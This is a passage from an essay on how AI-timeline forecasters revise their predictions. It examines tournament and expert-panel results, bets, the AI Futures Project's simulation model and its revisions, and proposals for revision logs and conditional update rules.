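Greenblatt's main reason for his 6% forecast was that trends pointed to slower progress, with an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos passed that mark in May, nearly eight months early. This weakens the premise behind his forecast, although a 3-hour horizon isn't close to powerful AI. He didn't say in his post what he would conclude if this happened.

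Some forecasters with short timelines have lengthened them after slow results and shortened them after fast ones. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic all dated AGI later over the course of 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland dated it sooner again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the estimated pace of actual progress had meanwhile risen to about 70–90% of what the scenario had predicted.

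### How groups of forecasters fared

A tournament collects forecasts from everyone who enters, not only from those who chose to write about themselves. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened in AI.

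| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

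The ratio is the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. The four results aren't independent, since they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent gives 65, which would lead a reader who had trusted the groups equally to put 98% on the experts for questions about AI. The Olympiad result alone would take that reader to 79%, and the right figure lies somewhere between the two.

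The tournament's results on other topics are a reason not to simply trust experts more. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. Climate and AI specialists both seem to have expected their own technology to improve quickly, and the AI specialists were closer to being right. Across all questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group did better than simple extrapolation of the current trend.

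The participants had also spent four months arguing, with rewards for persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. The questions that have since resolved have not settled the disagreement, because accuracy on them showed almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The tournament did not ask participants how the outcomes of these questions would change their risk estimates, so a superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad medal had not stated what their new estimate would be if it won.

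The superforecasters as a group seem to have shifted. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. By spring 2026 the superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a slightly earlier median date for AGI than the experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The 2022 and 2026 forecasts came from different questions and participants, so the comparison shows only that superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group.

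The panel provides a cleaner comparison. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 339 experts to forecast every month. The experts' first answers fell well short of what AI company leaders were predicting. In summer 2025, the experts were asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question nine months later.

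Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered electricity's level the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. These are small changes for a period of fast progress, but the averages hide larger individual changes. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The second survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced the Erdős result, so the famous problems did not influence these answers.

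The panel had also forecast those problems directly. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that some experts with low forecasts argued that the current kind of AI couldn't produce deep conceptual breakthroughs. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Others relied on the Clay Institute's rule that a solution must have been in print for two years before it can award the prize.

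The two arguments lead to the same low number but to very different updates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. AI has now produced proofs for two of the problems, but neither can satisfy the rule by the end of 2027, so the question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland will score well, and so will anyone who gave 2% because they believed AI was nowhere near solving the problems. The proofs contradict little in Mayland's forecast, but they show that the other forecaster's theory was wrong. Checking whether these forecasters updated therefore requires looking at their reasons.

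Mayland also said he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. This conflicts with van Fraassen's Reflection principle unless an overestimate, though less likely, would be a larger error.

### Moving the goalposts

The table sorts the responses by type. The last column lists what each person could have written beforehand to make the response easy to judge.

| Response | Example | What would have helped |
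|---|---|---|
| Full update | The LessWrong sceptic | A starting probability |
| Partial update | The expert panel | Forecasts conditional on particular results |
| Reinterpretation | De Toffoli and Duede, on what counts as a proof | A definition, before anyone had a proof |
| New condition | Marcus, on human guidance | The largest problem he would accept as a test |
| Announced change of conditions | Patel | Names for X, Y and Z |
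| Forecast reaffirmed | Anthropic, after the prediction about code | Signposts for 2026 |

Silence, probably the commonest response, has no row because it leaves nothing to quote.

Critics accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts because a sceptic who always finds another requirement can never be wrong. Sceptics usually reply that passing the old test did not mean what everyone had expected. Patel offers independent evidence for this reply. He estimates that AI companies earn about one ten-thousandth of what knowledge workers are paid, which is hard to explain if the models can do the work. De Toffoli and Duede have no similar evidence that the ordinary notion of proof had failed, and their reply depends on a definition.

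A good reason for adding a requirement doesn't determine how the forecast date should change. Patel names three former bottlenecks that AI has overcome: general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. Suppose three people each believed at the start that there was a 17% chance that the next bottleneck would be the last, and each has seen AI overcome three without AGI arriving. They may still draw different conclusions, depending on what they believed about the total number of bottlenecks.

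| Bottlenecks overcome without AGI | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6 | 17% | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| Each bottleneck has the same known chance of being the last | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Each has the same chance, but nobody knows what it is | 17% | 14% | 13% | 11% |

(The last row uses Davidson's formula with one virtual success.) All three people can say that AGI needs something more. The person in the top row should think AGI is getting closer, and the person in the bottom row should think the problem is harder than it looked. If bottlenecks are being solved faster than expected, all three have a reason to move their forecasts earlier, because each remaining wait is shorter.

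Patel's expectation that "X, Y, and Z" will follow continual learning puts him in one of the lower rows. That position is coherent, but until he specifies X, Y, and Z, no achievement short of AGI can count against it. His predictions about taxes and video editing make his view much easier to test. Critics who accuse sceptics of shifting the goalposts should also say which row they mean, because they often assume the top one.

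These cases can't show how often people honour their conditions, because they include only people who stated a condition, saw it met, and then wrote about it again. Suppose 100 sceptics each announce a condition, and 20 of them change their minds when it is met. If 80% of those 20 say so publicly, and only 10% of the other 80 publicly explain why they haven't, readers will find 16 people who changed their minds and 8 who didn't. Two thirds of the visible cases will be updates, though the true rate is one in five. The opposite bias is also possible, since critics like to collect examples of people who didn't update.

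The timing of events biases the sample as well. AI progressed quickly in 2026, so many more sceptics than believers had their predictions tested, and the main short-timeline predictions fall due in 2027. A survey could avoid much of this selection bias. The Forecasting Research Institute knows which 277 experts answered the Millennium question in 2025, and could ask all of them for a current AGI date and count the refusals.

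## Bets, published models and revision logs

Most people who said what would change their forecasts did not say by how much. Some forecasters have committed themselves in other ways, by betting money, publishing a model that turns evidence into dates, or keeping a public record of their revisions. These methods differ in how much of the revision they determine before the evidence arrives.

| | What it fixes beforehand | What it leaves to judgment | How it fails |
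|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | The event, the deadline and the stakes | What the result means for the date of AGI | The loser pays and keeps the same timeline, or nobody accepts |
| Published model | The calculation from inputs to dates | The inputs, and whether to believe the output | The authors change the model after a surprise |
| Revision log | Only the record, since old forecasts stay visible | The size of each change and the reason for it | The reasons come after the evidence and may be empty |

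### What accepted odds reveal

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his exams, and it earned a D. Caplan then bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, and Caplan admitted he was surprised.

The bet covers only exams. Caplan could lose it and still think AGI is a century away, if he decides exams are easier than jobs. Barnett could win without having a short timeline. Two years after GPT-4's result, he still thought US economic growth would take another 10 to 15 years to pass 5% a year.

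In 2022, Barnett and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu had made a broader offer to people with short timelines. They bet against a list of milestones for 2026, including high scores on written tests and a robot that could put away the dishes. People with short timelines should have thought these milestones more likely than other people did, so the offer came closer to testing a timeline. But a list can give a mixed result. Language models improved far faster on written tests than robots did in kitchens, and a bet that counts milestones treats the two alike, although a forecaster might care much more about one.

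The odds a forecaster accepts on a bet put a limit on one of her probabilities, so she would need to accept several bets to show how she would update. The forecaster from the first worked example could offer to buy or sell three tickets, each paying $1. The first costs 28 cents and pays if METR reports the month-long time horizon by the end of 2027. The other two pay if AGI arrives by the end of 2039. One costs 43 cents and is refunded if METR does not report that horizon in time, and the other costs 11 cents and is refunded if it does. Together, the three prices give her whole update rule, but the AGI tickets could tie up buyers' money until 2039.

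Bets on AGI arriving also pay out in a world where money may matter much less. Suppose Ada gives AGI by the end of 2039 a 50% chance and Ben gives it 9%. They agree that Ben will pay Ada if AGI arrives by then, and Ada will pay Ben if it doesn't. If Ada thinks a dollar will be worth a fraction m as much to her after AGI, she expects to gain only if Ben's stake is more than 1/m times hers. Ben expects to gain only if his stake is less than about ten times hers (0.91/0.09).

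| Value to Ada of a dollar after AGI | Ben's stake must exceed | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 1 times hers | Yes |
| One fifth | 5 times hers | Yes |
| One twentieth | 20 times hers | No |

If Ben shared Ada's view of money, his limit would rise in the same proportion and they could still bet. They fail to agree on a bet when they disagree about both when AGI will arrive and what life will be like afterwards. Outsiders also learn less from a refusal. If Ada turns down a bet at three to one, she may think AGI is unlikely, or she may think it is quite likely but doubt that her winnings will be of any use.

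Paying the believer first avoids this problem. In 2017 Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky need not repay if he is right. If he could have earned 2% above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030, so accepting made sense only if he saw at least a 35% chance of never having to repay. If he could have earned 5.5%, any chance above zero would have been enough. An observer therefore has to know what return Yudkowsky could have earned elsewhere before inferring a probability from the bet.

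A commenter on Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The commenter granted that the bet wouldn't suit people who are certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, but called that view extreme. Ada's case shows that someone can need much better odds without being certain of either outcome. The commenter also argued that believers should take cheap bank loans first, then accept the bet if it still benefits them. That is sound advice, but someone who declines the bet may have found a better loan.

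### A timeline model as a rule in code

The AI Futures Project publishes a model that anyone can run on its website. The forecaster chooses a value or range of values for each input, and the program calculates the dates.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December 2025 version starts from the trend in METR's time horizons. The user guesses the time horizon needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The program estimates how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would produce that horizon, then projects when a developer will have that much, allowing for slower growth in compute and staff and for AI speeding up its own development. Because the inputs are uncertain, it runs many simulations with different values, producing a spread of dates for the automated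 coder, the superhuman AI researcher and later milestones up to superintelligence.

Some of the inputs come from data, and the project describes the others as "intuitive guesses". One such guess is whether each doubling of the time horizon will come faster than the one before. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the forecast for an automated coder was 2029 if doublings sped up and 2034 if the doubling time stayed constant.

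The authors also use their own judgment to adjust the model's results after it has run. In December Kokotajlo added a year to the model's median for an automated coder, making it 2030, and Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, which the project published the next month, lists the authors' own forecasts and the model's outputs in separate rows.

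| Update | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | New METR data, a shorter doubling time and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods, based on coding speed and revenue |

The December version dated full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The authors wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. In the comparison that gives a five-year difference, they attributed only 0.6 years to time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The largest part, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which was partly the result of fixing mistakes in the old model. Slower projected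 growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did modelling the compute that experiments need. Lifland's median for AGI had already moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, when critics found faults in the old model, and to 2035 in November. The forecasters had largely been correcting their own work, though a sceptic could have taken the later dates as a sign that AI was falling short of their expectations.

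### How much of the April change was judgment

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median about 18 months earlier, from late 2029. Among other changes, he cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simplified calculation shows the rough effect of that cut. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes. Reaching a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12.3 doublings, and reaching one year takes 10.7. The calculation also assumes that the doubling time fell from five months to four.

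| | Five-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year requirement | 62 months | 49 months |
| One-year requirement | 54 months | 43 months |

The two changes together bring the date forward by about 19 months, which happens to be close to the real revision. Lowering the requirement accounts for eight of those months if he made that change first and six if he made it second, or about a third to two fifths of the total. The real model is more complicated, and a critic on LessWrong put the share at around half. By either estimate, a large part of the revision came from one person's impression of one model, and the rest came from METR's data and the authors' reading of the trend.

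Kokotajlo's impression could be good evidence, since he had used the model and benchmarks miss much of what users notice. But he had not said in December how impressive a model would have to be to change the requirement, or what he would do if the next one disappointed him.

He did publish a list in December of the evidence he would look for. Continued or faster growth in time horizons would shorten his timeline. So would revenue that at least quadrupled in 2026, while revenue that only doubled would lengthen it. Better data on how much AI speeds up programmers would lead him at least to re-estimate the model's inputs. Data on how steeply AI models' performance rises with time, compared with people's, could change his timeline a lot in either direction. He didn't say how large any of these changes would be, or how he would respond if revenue grew by between two and four times. He also wrote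 that he had private information and expected to revise towards somewhat shorter timelines once he knew more. Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, he should have made the expected part of that revision in December.

A reader of the April update asked Kokotajlo and colleagues how sensitive their forecasts were to future events. One of them answered that a clear acceleration in METR's trend would mean much shorter timelines, and that good studies of coding speed would be better evidence than METR's trend. The forecaster then asked whether a more quantitative answer would help. The reader hesitated, because forecasters can end up giving a precise figure that is easy to write down instead of what they believe. That is a real risk, but the forecasters were already putting precise figures into the model, and a range would have let them show how unsure they were.

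### Calculating the answer before the data arrive

The August version improved on this by adding a method simple enough to check by hand. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calls the speed-up that AI gives to programmers "coding uplift". An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, the wait for an automated coder is

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

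Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date, partly because it lets progress accelerate.

Anyone can use the formula to calculate the date implied by a new measurement. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 4 in April. The table applies the formula to three possible figures for August 2026, keeping the requirement at 20.

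| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

This is close to an update rule, since the forecaster could publish the table before the next survey and then look up the answer. A coherent forecaster shouldn't expect the table to move her forecast earlier or later on average, but readers can't check this because the table omits the probability of each result.

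Forecasters can still get very different dates from the same model and much the same news, because they can disagree about the inputs. After Anthropic announced Mythos, *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) put a one-month doubling time into the project's model, left the other inputs alone, and got a superhuman AI researcher in January 2027, though it warned that the pace might not last. The August update treated Mythos as a jump above the trend and corrected for it, which lengthened the doubling time estimated from Anthropic's surveys from about two months to 3.5.

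Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, and became slightly more confident. The authors said they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's result before choosing his inputs. Agreement among three methods is weaker evidence when the same person supplies the guesses for all of them.

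In December Kokotajlo moved the model's date by a year, but in August he moved it by only one month, because progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would have meant an automated coder in mid 2027. By then, however, each author was also choosing weights for the three methods, so some of the judgment had moved from the last step of the forecast to its inputs.

### When the evidence falls outside the model

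A model that runs many simulations contains an update rule for everything it simulates. To learn what an observation implies, the user discards the simulations that don't match it and looks at the dates in the rest. This automates the conditionalization that the forecaster with four periods did by hand.

In November, Lifland and colleagues translated METR's findings at Anthropic into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI and kept only the simulations that matched. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027, three months away. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates became later, because in the remaining simulations growth between May and November was slower than in most of those that matched only the November figure.

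In August, anyone could have calculated the February date by asking what the model implied if AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The authors would then have had to say whether they believed it. When the evidence arrived, they compared the model's date with simpler extrapolations instead of just adopting it. Most of the extrapolations gave dates between mid 2027 and mid 2028, and the authors announced that the milestone would probably come in 2027.

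They had good reasons for caution. Fewer than 4% of the simulations in Kokotajlo's version had reached 1.7, so the new forecast rested on a small and unusual group. METR's figure was also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and at the lower end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a result if the true acceleration was that high, and a 10% chance otherwise. Starting from 4%, the probability that the acceleration really was so high would be

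0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

With these invented numbers, most of the weight should stay on the slower simulations that the filter removed. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the model's original 4% may have been much too low.

Filtering also can't test an assumption that every simulation shares, such as the one about the step Tadepalli doubts, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. The December post called its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

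Measurement may also fail. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up on measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to test on people. On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In August, the project had added coding uplift and revenue to its model, giving it inputs other than time horizons.

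### Keeping a timeline under version control

Shortly after the April update, a writer on LessWrong complained that Kokotajlo's reasons were too vague to check. Kokotajlo had explained the cut from three years to one only by saying he was "impressed", without saying when he had changed his mind or what had impressed him. Anthropic announced Mythos five days after the update, and the writer estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 45 days or faster, which was shorter than the three months between updates.

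The writer proposed using version control, the software programmers use to record who changed a file, when and why. Each forecaster would keep a file with a probability distribution for an agreed milestone and would have to explain any change in a message. Readers could compare the versions line by line, and forecasters could keep separate branches for different scenarios.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that, unlike the project's existing practice, this would have many forecasters share one platform and make small revisions more often. The member said the project could revise more often by itself, but they were wary of committing to something that might become a chore. That worry proved reasonable, as the team was busy with other publications and did not release its next update until mid August, more than four months after the April one.

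A revision log would have explained some small discrepancies. In December Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and Lifland's was mid 2032, but the April post gives their starting points as late 2029 and early 2032. The differences may come from rounding or an unannounced revision. In August the project also announced that its forecasts now assumed AI would develop as fast as technically possible. Some authors had already assumed this, while the project's documentation had implied the opposite, so the medians in the earlier table don't all describe the same event.

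Once a log has enough entries, readers can also use it to check the forecaster. They can add up the squared changes in her probability of AGI by a fixed date and see whether the total is larger than a coherent forecaster should expect. They can also check whether her revisions tend to go in the same direction as the ones before them. Medians are less suitable for these checks because they drift later whenever time passes without AGI.

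But a revision log doesn't commit its author to anything about the future. "Impressed by the new model" is as vague in a version-control message as in a blog post, and someone who makes a small change every week can always find a small reason for it. The writer's proposal would show when Kokotajlo changed his mind, but not what would have kept him from changing it.

### Cotra's yearly predictions

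Cotra registers her predictions for the coming year and scores the previous year's. In December 2024 she answered a survey by the forecasting group Sage, and she published the results on Planned Obsolescence along with her forecasts for 2026. She had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from 2% to 24% about a week after she registered her predictions.

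Her largest error was on revenue. She expected the annualized revenue of the leading AI companies to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion during 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. She then learned that the starting figure was perhaps $6.4 billion, in which case her growth rate would have given $24 billion and cut the error by about half. Because she registered a dollar amount rather than the growth multiple she had forecast, the mistake in the survey's baseline carried over into her prediction.

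Her median for December 2026 was $110 billion. She described this as about a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. When a dated list includes the starting figure, readers can spot such a slip and ask which number she meant. A fivefold increase, to about $150 billion, would have met Kokotajlo's test for shorter timelines, but 3.6 times falls in the range for which he had given no answer.

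Cotra's forecast also covers the possibility that METR can't give a figure. Her median for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, which she guessed would be around 40 hours.

She gave AI a 10% chance of nearly automating all AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of beating the top human experts in every field. She did not link these probabilities to her benchmark forecasts. She could have stated what her probability of automated research by the end of 2028 would be if the time horizon passed 40 hours, or if it stayed below 15. Scoring her predictions would then have shown her how far to revise her timeline. Instead, the scores show how well she predicted the year, and in August she still had to decide what the faster-than-expected results meant for her timeline.

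### Combining them

Of the three, a published model comes closest to an update rule because it can link a result to a forecast date before anyone knows the result. It loses this advantage if its authors can rewrite it afterwards, so it needs a revision log. Before METR's next report, the AI Futures Project could save a dated copy of its model and filter the simulations for each plausible result. It would then publish the median date for each result, along with that result's probability, and enter both in the log. The calculation should weight each simulation by how likely METR would be to report that result if the simulation were correct, so that an uncertain measurement isn't treated as exact.

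When the report comes out, the log would need three entries. The first gives the date from the saved model. The second describes the repairs to the model and gives the date the repaired version produces from the same evidence. The third gives the author's own forecast after considering everything else, including impressions that the model's inputs don't capture. If the project had done this from August, readers could have seen how much of November's revision came from the saved model, how much from repairs and how much from opinion.

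Bets are best placed on the signposts. A bet on METR's next figure settles within months, probably while money is still useful, and it tests the probability that the model's authors assign to a hit, which they might otherwise choose carelessly. Kokotajlo and Erdil could also bet on whether AI can replace Erdil's machine-learning engineers by late 2027. The stakes would give both men a reason to agree on the wording, but they would still have to write down what the loser will believe afterwards.
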